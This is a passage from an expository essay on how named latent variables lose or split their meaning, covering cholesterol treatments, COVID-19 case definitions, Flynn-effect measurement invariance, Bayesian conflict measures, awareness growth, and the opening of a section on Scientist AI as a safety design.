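| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In this population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. An observational study would therefore find heart disease in 61% of people with medium total cholesterol. A drug that brought patients to the medium level by raising HDL would produce a rate of 10%, and one that did it by raising LDL would produce 80%. A randomised trial of either drug would measure only that drug's rate, and the results wouldn't show that the rate depended on how the drug worked. Randomisation can't correct a treatment variable that covers two different treatments, although it usually protects against misleading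 correlations.

Spirtes and Scheines also considered what a causal search program could infer from data on total cholesterol, heart disease and two further diseases, one caused by HDL and one by LDL. If the program assumes only one way to set each variable, it infers that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the two further diseases. In fact, raising HDL increases the probability of the disease it causes from 0.2 to 0.9. Allowing for ambiguity changes five of the program's 12 answers about one variable's effect on another from "none" to "can't tell". Two of the five had been wrong, those about the effects of total cholesterol on the two further diseases. The other three had been right, because heart disease affects neither total cholesterol nor either of the further diseases.

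Whether total cholesterol is a bad variable depends on the outcome being predicted. In another version of the example, medium total cholesterol carries a 0.3 risk of heart disease, whichever component is high. The total is then adequate for predicting heart disease, though it remains ambiguous for the disease that HDL causes.

The fix is to replace the node for total cholesterol with one for each component, and blood tests now commonly report both. But somebody first had to discover the components. Until then, the conflicting experiments were evidence that something was wrong, and a researcher could as easily have blamed the patients or the quality of the trials.

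### Why an effect fails to transfer

Suppose two towns adopt different diets that each raise total cholesterol by 10 units. In the northern town, the increase consists of nine units of LDL and one of HDL, so the risk of heart disease changes by 0.18 − 0.03 = +0.15. In the southern town, it consists of five units of each, so the risk changes by 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. A careful study in either town would correctly estimate the effect there. But a health agency that applied the northern result in the south would get even the direction of the effect wrong, although LDL and HDL affect people the same way in both towns.

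The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) makes the same point about a trial of heart transplants whose protocol doesn't specify how experienced the surgeons should be. The average effect will differ in a community with a different mix of surgeons, even if every hospital follows the protocol exactly. Two trials with identical protocols and populations can also have different results. If experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients in one trial, almost nobody dies. If the other trial assigns surgeons without regard to risk, many high-risk patients die under inexperienced ones.

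VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for a person's outcome under treatment a in version k. Researchers can ignore the versions if

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every person and every pair of versions k and k′

Different versions of a treatment may have the same effect on one outcome but different effects on another, as with total cholesterol. When the effects differ, researchers can treat each version as a separate treatment, provided they know which version each patient received.

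Sometimes it is better not to split the variable. A patient who can't choose the surgeon needs to know the average result over the surgeons who might operate. A health service that can't have its best surgeon perform every operation also needs an average. VanderWeele and Hernan show that researchers can sometimes estimate such an average without recording which version of the treatment each patient received. "Surgery" is then a useful variable even though it lumps different surgeons together, but the estimate is reliable only while the mix of surgeons stays about the same.

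According to *Causal Inference*, researchers can never be certain that they have divided a treatment finely enough, and they have to rely on agreement among experts. Experts on exercise ignore whether people run clockwise or anticlockwise around a park, but they would have to reconsider if somebody showed that leaning to the right while running is harmful. The textbook also predicts that future scientists will restate today's questions about obesity in terms of cellular changes that we barely understand. The problem resembles Waismann's open texture because nobody can list in advance the distinctions that will matter, though here new evidence about outcomes can show that a distinction is needed.

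### Pearl's defence of causes that nobody can set directly

The same textbook argues that "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms" is too vague to study. In its example, a man called Zeus dies of a heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but has no fatal heart attack before 50 if he gains it by eating more. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this standard would prevent epidemiologists from counting obesity, high cholesterol or high blood pressure as causes. It says they would have to study only interventions and depart from practices that have served the field well.

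In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) argues that the critics confuse a cause with the means of changing it. The expression do(X = x) stands for an imaginary, minimal intervention that sets X to x and leaves everything else alone, including the processes that respond to X. When X is obesity, the side effects of diets and exercise programmes are not effects of X. Pearl compares obesity with the pressure of a gas, which nobody can change without also changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas, although drivers still talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride.

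Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, explains how such effects can be useful in practice. Suppose a diet changes X by a units, each unit of X changes life expectancy by b years, and the diet affects life expectancy in no other way. In a linear model, the diet's effect is then

a × b

If b is zero, no diet that works only through X can lengthen anyone's life, including diets nobody has invented yet. Researchers can also estimate b in a study of one diet and use it to predict the effect of another. They can't test b by setting X directly, but they can test the model that produced it. For example, they can assign a diet at random and compare its effect with the one they had calculated from the model and observational data.

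For total cholesterol, b doesn't transfer between the two towns in the example. It is +0.015 per unit in the north and −0.005 in the south. Pearl's comparison with tyre pressure works because the tyre responds to the pressure itself, regardless of which combination of volume, temperature and gas produced it. With the invented risks for LDL and HDL, the heart responds to each component separately rather than to their sum. No single minimal intervention raises the total, because raising either component alone would do so.

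Pearl's theory can accommodate this. Pearl concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which is really a list of factors, and assumes that researchers can model their joint effect. Pearl also says that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of possible effects instead of a single one. Setting total cholesterol to medium is such an action, and its effects would range from 0.1 to 0.8, the same figures that Spirtes and Scheines recommend reporting.

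The two sides therefore disagree less about cholesterol than their general statements suggest. A named cause is safe to transfer if everything downstream responds to it alone, but it is hard to know when this holds. An encyclopedia entry that Pearl quotes suggests that even HDL and LDL may be too coarse, since it attributes the protection to "functional" HDL and the harm from LDL partly to the number and size of the particles.

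### Counting COVID-19 cases in China

In an epidemic, the number of new infections is a latent variable, and officials observe only the cases that doctors confirm. A case definition connects the two by specifying who counts as a case. China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its definition of COVID-19 between 15 January and 3 March 2020. The initial version required a link with Wuhan, four clinical signs of viral pneumonia and full sequencing of the virus's genome, so it excluded most mild infections.

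Tsang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve*, estimated how much each change raised the share of infections that officials counted:

| Change | Main difference | Increase in the share counted (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 to 2 | A PCR test could replace sequencing, and antibiotics no longer had to have failed | 7.1 times (4.8–10.9) |
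| Version 2 to 4 | Links with other affected areas counted, and two of three types of clinical sign were enough | 2.8 times (1.9–4.2) |
| Version 4 to 5 | In Hubei province, which includes Wuhan, doctors could diagnose patients from chest images without a virus test | 4.2 times (2.6–7.3) |

Version 3 changed only the severity categories. Multiplied together, the three estimates imply that the same number of infections would have produced about 83 times as many recorded cases under version 5 as under version 1.

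Such changes distort the growth rate because

recorded cases = infections × share counted

Suppose infections double every week, a growth rate of about 0.10 per day. Over two weeks they increase fourfold. If the share of infections that is recorded also rises 2.8-fold in that time, recorded cases increase 11.2-fold. The epidemic then appears to grow by 0.17 per day, doubling every four days.

The real figures moved by a similar amount. Tsang and colleagues calculated them separately for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of mainland China, and the table gives the range across the three regions:

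| Before 23 January 2020 | Ignoring the changes in definition | Correcting for them |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per day | 0.15–0.19 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Doubling time in days | 3.6–4.5 | 7.0–8.7 |
| People infected by each early case | 2.8–3.5 | 1.8–2.0 |

They also estimated that if version 5 had applied throughout, with enough tests, China would have confirmed about 232,000 cases by 20 February instead of 55,508.

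Only the change to version 5 was easy to notice. Hubei began applying it on 12 February. *Survival-Convolution Models for Predicting COVID-19 Cases and Assessing Effects of Mitigation Strategies* reports a total of 19,198 cases for that day and the next, and treats the two days' counts as outliers. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media to Predict COVID-19* also corrected for this surge, but not for the other changes, because they seemed minor and their release dates did not coincide with sudden jumps in the counts.

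If Tsang and colleagues are right, this was a mistake, because the change from version 1 to version 2 had the largest effect. That change came when cases were few and already rising quickly, so its effect looked like part of the epidemic's growth. The Commission also did not initially publish the first two versions, so outside researchers could not have read about the change.

But the sizes of these factors depend on strong assumptions. Case counts give only the product of the number of infections and the share of them that were counted. To separate the two, Tsang and colleagues assumed that infections in each region grew at a constant rate until the lockdowns began on 23 January, and that each new definition had the same effect everywhere, so their model treats sudden departures from steady growth as effects of the definitions. They point out that a rapid increase in the number of available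 tests can have much the same effect on the counts, so the direction of the correction is more certain than its size.

This was mainly a broken link between infections and records, since the meaning of being infected did not change. Because the definitions were explicit, researchers could repair the link by comparing the texts, dating each change and adding a factor for it, without discarding the rest of the model. They couldn't do this for the earliest 41 confirmed cases because they couldn't find the definition that doctors had used.

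### Test scores across generations

Psychologists infer abilities from people's answers to tests, and they have developed a procedure for checking whether the connection between the two stays the same. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of obtaining each score, whatever group they belong to:

P(scores | ability, group) = P(scores | ability)

The groups may be countries, sexes or generations. In the terms used for explicit models, the observation model has to be the same in every group. Psychologists try to test whether it is, whereas Khemakhem and colleagues had to assume something similar to prove their theorem.

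They usually start from a factor model:

score on a subtest = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The loading is again the weight on the latent variable, and the intercept is the average score of people with an ability of zero. Researchers fit the model to all the groups together and add requirements in stages. They first require the same subtests to measure the same abilities in each group, then add equal loadings, equal intercepts and finally equal amounts of noise. They reject a requirement if it makes the model fit noticeably worse.

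Many researchers believed that equal loadings were sufficient. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, explain why they also have to test the intercepts. Suppose that an older generation's results follow these equations:

vocabulary = 10 + 2 × ability + noise
puzzles = 10 + 2 × ability + noise

A younger generation has the same average ability, zero, but has had more practice with puzzles, which raises the puzzle intercept to 13. The loadings are still equal. The younger generation scores three points higher on puzzles and the same on vocabulary, so its average over the two subtests is 1.5 points higher. A psychologist who trusted the equal loadings would conclude that ability had risen by 0.75. But a rise of 0.75 would have added 1.5 points to each subtest, so a model with equal intercepts fits the scores badly.

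Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this procedure to the Flynn effect, the rise in scores on intelligence tests from one generation to the next. They analysed new data from three Dutch tests:

- an adult intelligence test, with results from 1967 and 1999
- a test of various aptitudes, from 1984 and 1995
- a children's intelligence test, from 1982 and 1993

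They also reanalysed results from two earlier studies by other researchers. They concluded that measurement invariance between generations was untenable. Some but not all subtests had a uniform bias, meaning that people of one generation scored higher than equally able people of the other by the same amount at every level of ability. A rise in the abilities that the tests are meant to measure therefore can't explain all of the rise in scores, though it could still explain part of it.

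Psychologists can respond by giving each biased subtest a separate intercept for each generation and comparing abilities on the remaining subtests. Yet the scores don't always show which subtest is biased. In the example with puzzles and vocabulary, two explanations fit the averages equally well:

| | Ability of the younger generation | Vocabulary intercept | Puzzle intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice made the puzzles easier | 0 | 10 | 13 |
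| Old-fashioned words made the vocabulary subtest harder | 1.5 | 7 | 10 |

The choice determines whether ability appears to have risen at all. More subtests would help if most of them agreed, but someone would still have to assume that the majority was unbiased. The procedure also can't detect a change that affects every subtest in proportion to its loading. If more generous marking added two points to both subtests, the result would look exactly like a one-unit rise in ability.

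Later studies suggest that the changes in scores differed from place to place. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, examined intelligence scores from the Norwegian armed forces, which rose and later fell. The gains did not correspond uniformly to a rise in general mental ability. The fall came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning, and changes in general ability did not account for it. Nordmo and colleagues warn against comparing such scores over time without allowing for changes in the tests.

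*Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) reports a fall in reasoning scores among German students on a measure that did pass the invariance tests. It also reports tentative evidence that the correlations between different mental abilities are weakening. Weaker correlations would be a more serious problem for the concept of general intelligence than a biased subtest. Psychologists use a single general variable because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. If that tendency weakened enough, "more intelligent" could have several reasonable extensions, as "red" did once someone found a red, furred cube. This case fits well with Franklin and colleagues' claim that concepts refer to collections of correlated features.

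### When the rest of the model changes a variable's meaning

The meaning of a latent variable can also change while people, tests and the world stay the same. In 1976, the sociologist Ronald Burt described how this happens when software estimates a whole model at once, and called it interpretational confounding. The researcher has one meaning in mind, but the estimates give the variable another, which depends partly on what else is in the model.

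Suppose a psychologist measures anxiety by worry and sleeplessness, which have a correlation of 0.4. The psychologist wants to know how anxiety affects some outcome, and assumes that anxiety accounts for all the correlations among the three measurements. If every variable has a variance of 1, the correlation between two measurements is the product of their loadings on anxiety. This gives

(loading of worry)² = r(worry, sleeplessness) × r(worry, outcome) / r(sleeplessness, outcome)

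where r is the correlation between two measurements. The outcome appears in the formula, so replacing it can change the loading. Two studies of the same people might give these results:

| | Outcome: visits to the doctor | Outcome: driving errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of worry with sleeplessness | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correlation of worry with the outcome | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation of sleeplessness with the outcome | 0.3 | 0.6 |
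| Loading of worry on anxiety | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Loading of sleeplessness on anxiety | 0.45 | 0.89 |

"Anxiety" is mostly worry in the study of doctor visits and mostly sleeplessness in the study of driving errors. Someone who combined the two results might conclude that treating anxiety would reduce both doctor visits and driving errors, even though the studies were mostly about different symptoms. Each model reproduces its three correlations exactly, so a test of fit would not reveal a problem with either.

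The argument that people can inspect and change explicit variables one at a time holds for the Animal network, because people write its tables by hand. It may not hold for a model that software re-estimates after every change, because replacing one outcome can alter the meaning of a variable that nobody meant to change.

Psychologists can guard against this by settling the loadings before they add an outcome. With only two measures, they have to assume something, for instance that worry and sleeplessness count equally, which gives each a loading of about 0.63. A third measure, such as muscle tension, would let them estimate the loadings instead. If the loadings are fixed as equal, the model predicts that worry and sleeplessness correlate equally with doctor visits. The actual correlations are 0.6 and 0.3, so the model fits badly. They can then add an arrow from worry to doctor visits, and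 "anxiety" keeps the meaning it had before.

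## Whether an explicit model notices that a variable has splintered

The psychologist who fixed the loadings in advance found the problem with "anxiety" because the model then fitted the data badly. Advocates of explicit models might hope that people can generally use a model's probabilities to detect when a named variable has splintered. Whether they can depends mostly on which features the model observes.

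Bayes' rule alone gives little warning that a variable has splintered. In the Animal network, a white animal with a cat's shape has a probability of 0.0099, half from white cats and half from cat-shaped dogs. The model therefore gives cat and dog 0.5 each, the same as before anyone looked at the animal, so these two probabilities don't show whether the animal is strange or just hasn't been examined.

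### Findings that clash

Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues (1990), in *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict*, proposed a measure that separates the two. (HUGIN is a program for calculating with Bayesian networks.) Findings from an ordinary case usually support one another, so they should be more probable together than if they were independent. The measure compares these two probabilities:

conf(x, y, …) = log₂ [P(x) × P(y) × … / P(x, y, …)]

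A positive value suggests a conflict. In the Animal network, half of all animals are white and half have a cat's shape, so a white animal with a cat's shape scores log₂(0.25 / 0.0099), or about 4.7. A black animal with a cat's shape scores about −1.0. An animal that nobody has examined scores 0.

In an example from the paper, earthquakes can set off Mr Holmes's burglar alarm, so he installs a seismometer that should react to both earthquakes and a burglar's footsteps. The alarm then goes off while the seismometer shows no vibration. The network still gives ordinary-looking probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake, but the conflict is 4.5.

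Jensen and colleagues also tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for medical diagnosis. An expert supplied a complete set of findings for a healthy muscle, and the conflict came to 23.3, meaning the findings would have been about ten million times as probable if they had been independent. Because the total breaks down into local conflicts between groups of findings, the researchers could trace the problem to one part of the network. The expert had given them an amplitude of 200 microvolts instead of 540, and with the correct figure the total fell to −1.5. This supports the claim that faults are easier to locate in an explicit model, although here the fault was in the data and the variables were sound.

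A high score doesn't show what kind of fault has occurred. A network for monitoring pregnancy might receive a man's blood sample, and its probabilities can't distinguish this from a laboratory error. In the Animal network, a silver fox scores 4.7, the same as a white cat. A high score can also come from a rare case that the model covers. Suppose Holmes's network includes floods, which have a prior probability of 0.001 and can set off the alarm. The two findings still have a conflict of 4.5, but they make a flood about 2^5.6, or 49, times as probable as before. Since 5.6 is more than 4.5, a flood could explain the conflict, but the network can represent this explanation only because someone included floods in it. When Holmes sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 0.84.

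MUNIN's designers gave some variables an extra value called "other" to allow for causes nobody had thought of. They didn't know what "other" stood for, so they set its probabilities by feeding the network conflicting data and adjusting the tables until "other" became probable at the right times. Jensen and colleagues add that such values can greatly increase the amount of calculation.

The measure is more informative over many cases. In the environment for which the modeller built the Animal network, about 2% of animals score 4.7 and the average score is −0.86. In the town where coat colour is unrelated to species, half of the animals score 4.7 and the average is +1.84, so staff would learn within a few dozen animals that something had changed. Nielsen and Jensen (2006) used the same measure to build an alert system for industrial plants, and illustrated it with data from a coal-fired power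 station.

Now suppose someone brings the shelter a robot cat with black fur. It scores −1.0, and the model gives "cat" a probability of over 99.9%. Whether a robot cat is a cat is the kind of question that splinters a concept, but the model observes nothing that distinguishes the robot from a living animal. The white cat, which is clearly a cat, scored 4.7. So in these two cases, the measure is high where the concept is sound and low where it has splintered.

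The measure works better for Armstrong's rubes and bleggs. A red, furred cube produces a conflict if the model has a hidden type with both colour and texture as its signs, but not if colour is the only sign. The measure can therefore reveal that a concept has splintered only if the model observes at least two of the features that used to go together. A model of death that includes both heartbeat and decay would probably give a high score to a patient whose heart stopped hours ago but whose body shows no decay.

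### Confidence in the least bad hypothesis

A model often does not become less certain as its assumptions fail, because Bayesian updating compares hypotheses only with one another. If all of them are false, it still moves probability towards those that fit the data least badly.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with a fair coin. The model contains only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by four, and each tail divides them by four. If 100 flips produce 55 heads and 45 tails, those odds grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, although both hypotheses are equally wrong. A fair coin gives a result at least this uneven, in either direction, about 37% of the time.

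Allowing every value between 20% and 80% would solve the problem for the coin, but larger models can predict badly even when they contain a good hypothesis. In the published version of their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) generated points around a horizontal line. About half had random horizontal positions between −1 and 1 and noisy heights, and the rest lay exactly at (0, 0). The model contained polynomials of degree up to 50, including the correct horizontal line, and its only false assumption was that the noise was equally large everywhere. After 100 points, Bayesian inference had fitted a curve that predicted badly.

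In further experiments with many irrelevant predictors, the standard method eventually recovered, but it needed far more data with 100 possible predictors than with 50. When the noise assumption was correct, the extra predictors did no harm. Several other common model selection methods, including some forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with the data.

This happens because a blend of bad curves can imitate a noise pattern that no single curve in the model can express. Many different curves pass close to (0, 0) and spread out elsewhere, so averaging over them gives predictions that are precise at zero and vague everywhere else, much like the real noise. The blend can therefore give the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, even though it estimates the line poorly. Coefficients that should be zero become nonzero and compensate for the missing noise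 variable.

A named latent variable can also absorb variation that the rest of the model leaves unexplained. Suppose every animal in the shelter is now a white dog and the light is dim half the time. In good light, the camera records a white coat 90% of the time and, independently, a dog's shape 90% of the time. In dim light, it does the same with a black coat and a cat's shape. Software that re-estimates the Animal network's tables can fit these records perfectly by using "cat" for dim light. This resembles interpretational confounding, but is caused by a change in the surroundings. If the network also has a node for sound, the new tables will assign barking to cats. Anyone who reads the tables will see the mistake, which would be harder to find in a network without named variables.

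The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen recommend is to make the model learn more slowly. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. A learning rate of 0.4 would reduce the million-to-one odds in the coin example to 256 to 1. SafeBayes, their method for choosing η, predicts each data point from the earlier ones. It scores individual hypotheses drawn from the posterior, so a set of bad hypotheses can't score well just because their combined prediction is good. SafeBayes chose about 0.4 for the polynomial data and performed very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was hardly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating and sometimes better.

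People can also take a low η as a warning that the posterior has failed to concentrate on good hypotheses. But Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their *Supplementary material* that SafeBayes can't handle every kind of misspecification. It would not help with the dogs in dim light either, because the re-estimated model fits those records perfectly and is wrong only about what "cat" means.

### Comparing simulated data with real data

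Statisticians often look for misspecification with a posterior predictive check. They fit the model and use it to simulate many data sets of the same size as the real one. They then choose a feature, such as the largest value, and calculate how often it is at least as extreme in a simulated data set as in the real one.

For the Animal network, a sensible feature is the number of animals whose colour and shape disagree. The original tables predict about two in every 100. If a new group of 100 contains six, the staff should look into it, because only about 1.5% of simulated groups will have six or more. A group of 100 from the town with unrelated coat colours would contain about 50, which almost never happens in simulation.

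The result depends on which feature the staff count. If they had counted black animals instead, the count would have been about 50 in both the model's simulations and the town, and the check would have shown no difference. Checks can also be too lenient because they use the same data for fitting and checking. If the modeller estimates the proportion of black animals from the records, simulated groups will have about the right number even after a change in the town. Checking against data held back from the fitting avoids this second problem.

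A predictive check tests whether the model reproduces the observations, and a variable can change its meaning without affecting that. If the records contain only colour and shape, no choice of feature or held-back data would reveal the robot cat. Fresh records from the dim shelter would also pass the check, because they follow the same pattern as the records used to estimate the tables.

A second source of information about the same latent variable can help reveal a problem with the model. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* discusses models that combine several imperfect sources to estimate something hard to measure directly. If hospital records imply 10,000 infections and a blood survey implies 40,000, a model in which both depend on the same number of infections will fit badly. With only the hospital records, the model could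 have fit well with an estimate of 10,000. The conflict may come from the prior, the assumed link between infections and records, or the structure of the model, and people have to find out which.

### Changing ontology by ordinary updating

An idealised Bayesian reasoner does not need to look for missing variables, because its prior already includes every hypothesis it might come to believe. Armstrong thinks such a reasoner would go through a change of ontology without noticing anything special.

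Suppose the reasoner starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton's physics over Einstein's, and each new observation is twice as probable under Einstein's. After ten observations the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of Einstein's. Each observation changes the odds by the same factor of two, and no step marks the change from one kind of mass to two. A goal about "mass" could therefore become ambiguous without anything unusual appearing in the reasoner's records.

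People and real machines can't store every hypothesis in advance, so *Human Priors, Features and Models, Languages, and Solomonoff Induction* describes splintering as what happens when someone has seen enough unusual cases to make a change of "language" worthwhile. For such reasoners, adding a new variable is a distinct event that takes effort.

This gives hand-built models a modest advantage, since somebody has to add the new node and can check then which goals refer to the old one. A system that searches a huge space of explicit programs is closer to the ideal reasoner. Its best program may use one kind of mass one day and two the next. The system's own probabilities would show only that one program had become more probable than another, so people would have to compare the programs' variables to discover the split.

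### Sharing out probability after a split

Once people know that a variable needs new values, they have to give them probabilities. Bayes' rule doesn't say how, because the new values were not in the model before. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities:

P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B), for all old possibilities A and B

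Suppose a shelter's model gives cats a probability of 0.6, dogs 0.3 and rabbits 0.1. If the staff split "cat" into house cat and wildcat, the total probabilities for cats, dogs and rabbits stay the same, and the two new values share the 0.6. If they instead add foxes with a probability of 0.2, the other three probabilities shrink to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, and cats are still twice as probable as dogs.

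The rule doesn't determine how house cats and wildcats should share the 0.6, or that foxes should get 0.2. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption to narrow the choice. If the staff thought of foxes because they found a damaged rabbit hutch, the ratio of rabbits to dogs should probably change too. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) treats such cases as two steps, first becoming aware of the new possibility and then updating on the evidence that came with it.

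Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses two examples to raise a more basic problem. In one, you are staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer, so "a tenant is singing" also has a probability of 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule would keep the probabilities of "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" equal, which gives the other tenant a probability of zero. It seems better to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability of "a tenant is singing" rise.

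In the other example, you are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads, tails and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Heads and tails should stay equally probable, and the probability of "lion" should fall. The two examples start with the same probabilities but require different revisions, so no rule that uses only those probabilities can give both.

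Steele and Stefansson (2020), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality. They defend a restricted version that applies only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the comparison between A and B. Mahtani shows that the restricted version gives a sensible answer for the flat but not for the coin, where it would allow heads and "lion" to fall to 0.4 each and Stonehenge to get 0.2, making tails more probable than heads. Mahtani attributes the difference between the two cases to dispositions that people already have towards possibilities they have not consciously considered.

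Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that one should work out how the set of possibilities has changed before extending the probabilities to it. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the orthodox Bayesian view, on which a new possibility always divides an old one. Foxes would then be split off from an existing catch-all, such as "some other animal". This answer is neat in principle, but MUNIN's designers found it hard to give a catch-all sensible probabilities.

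A Bayesian network can help here because it records which variables depend on which, as well as their probabilities. In a network for the coin, an arrow runs from the side that lands up to the engraving. Adding Stonehenge changes only the engraving table, so heads and tails keep their probabilities. In a network for the flat, the main variable is the person singing, and it determines whether the singer is a tenant. Adding a person changes the table for the main variable, which changes the probability of "a tenant". Both graphs give the intuitive answer only because somebody drew them with the right structure. A modeller who made "tenant or landlord" the main variable would get the wrong answer for the flat.

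Even a perfect rule for probabilities would not settle which kind of cat the shelter should send home with families.

### Quick reactions and long-run accuracy

The link between a variable and its signs can also change even when the variable needs no new values. In *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, Kummerfeld and Danks (2013) examine how fast an estimate should follow such a change. Statisticians usually want an estimator to be consistent, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the right answer if the world stays the same and the data keep coming. Kummerfeld and Danks propose a second virtue, diligence. An estimator is diligent if, after any change, it has some chance of finding the new answer within a fixed amount of new data, however much old data it has received.

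Suppose a vet has recorded the true species of 10,000 animals, and 1% of them had an unusual colour. The shelter then moves to the town where the figure is 50%. After 100 animals there, the average over all the records is only about 1.5%, and it takes about 10,000 more animals to pass 25%. An average over just the last 100 animals reaches about 50% once the new records fill the window. But this shorter average was less accurate before the move. With a true rate of 1%, a window of 100 animals contains no unusual colours about 37% of the time, and further data never improve this.

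Kummerfeld and Danks prove that no statistical estimator can be both consistent and diligent, except when the possible models are so far apart that some data would prove a change. A consistent method has to ignore more and more strange data as its evidence grows, so the longer the stable period before a change, the longer the method can stay wrong afterward, without limit. A diligent method sometimes mistakes chance variation for a change. The choice between them depends on which error does more harm, and for a goal whose meaning depends on the estimate, a long undetected error may well be worse.

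The theorem covers re-estimating the tables of a fixed model. It doesn't apply to adding the missing variable, but people need to know what to add. One of the paper's examples is a single variable for *Staphylococcus* bacteria that combines ordinary and penicillin-resistant strains. Penicillin used to reduce the bacteria, but its effect weakened as resistant strains spread, so the lumping shows up in the data as a broken link between penicillin and the bacteria. Re-estimating the effect would track this change, but people would have to split the variable to explain it.

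Some changes produce no anomaly at all. The size of a fish stock is a latent variable, and before the North Atlantic cod fishery collapsed in 1992, scientists relied heavily on reports of how much fishermen caught for a given effort. In the simplest model,

catch per unit of effort = catchability × stock

If the stock halves while fishing becomes twice as effective, the catch stays the same and the model fits as well as before. Kummerfeld and Danks say the cod population fell to less than 1% of its original size, and attribute the collapse to the assumption that relationships like the one between catch and stock were stable. Surveys with standardised equipment were more reliable but expensive, so scientists used them sparingly.

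### Disagreement between networks

A deep network has no named findings, so one cannot calculate the conflict between them. A common substitute is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works when the training data allow several answers and the starting point determines which one a network learns, but it fails when all the networks learn the same shortcut. If colour is easier to learn than shape, five networks trained on black cats and white dogs may all rely on colour, and all five will then classify a white cat as a dog.

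Researchers can instead reward the networks for differing. They give two networks the labelled training pictures and some unlabelled ones from the new town, then train them to agree on the first set and disagree on the second. The networks can do both if one uses colour and the other uses shape. A person can then label a single white cat to show which is right. BEARS, a method for flagging ambiguous concepts in neuro-symbolic systems, also trains its extractors to differ.

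This kind of disagreement is closer to Armstrong's definition of splintering than the conflict measure is, because the two networks may extend the goal in conflicting ways. People can do the same with an explicit model by writing several versions of a goal and comparing them. Ordinary Bayesian averaging is a poor substitute. In the coin example, the two hypotheses disagreed completely about the next flip, but one had almost no effect on the model's prediction because the odds against it were a million to one.

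Armstrong also proposes that an agent should become cautious when several extensions of its goal fit the training data. A simple way to be cautious is to judge each action by its worst result under any of the extensions. Suppose an agent trained to produce rubes can make either 100 red, furred cubes or 50 ordinary rubes. The first plan scores 100 if the goal means "red things" and 0 if it means "smooth things". The second plan scores 50 either way. An agent that gives the two extensions equal weight and averages the scores has no preference, while the cautious agent makes the ordinary rubes.

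The agent can be cautious only about extensions that someone or something has generated. If both readings come from a model without a feature for texture, the furred cubes look safe. Too many extensions make the agent overcautious, because almost any action will be bad under at least one of them, and the agent may have to stop and ask people what they meant.

Deep networks have one clear advantage in detecting novelty. A detector that works on the whole picture could react to the robot cat's metal joints, which an explicit model never receives if its concept extractor passes on only "black" and "cat-shaped". But the detector might react just as strongly to a new camera, and its alarm would not show which concept, if any, was affected. Running it alongside the conflict measure would cover more cases than either alone, though both would still miss a robot with no visible joints.

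## Safety designs that reason over explicit latent variables

Some proposals for safe AI rely on named variables keeping their meanings even when no detector raises an alarm. Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses sentences as variables. Guaranteed safe AI relies on proofs about how an AI will behave in a mathematical model of the world. Both groups of designers have published many of their assumptions about how their variables connect to reality.

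### Why Scientist AI's theories should be readable

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. It would have a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. The system would keep many theories at once, giving more weight to shorter theories and to those that make the data more probable.

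Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Bengio and colleagues expect this to favour many small causal mechanisms with few variables each. A theory could still consist of the settings of a specialised neural network, but it would be long, and therefore less probable than any shorter theory that explained the data equally well.

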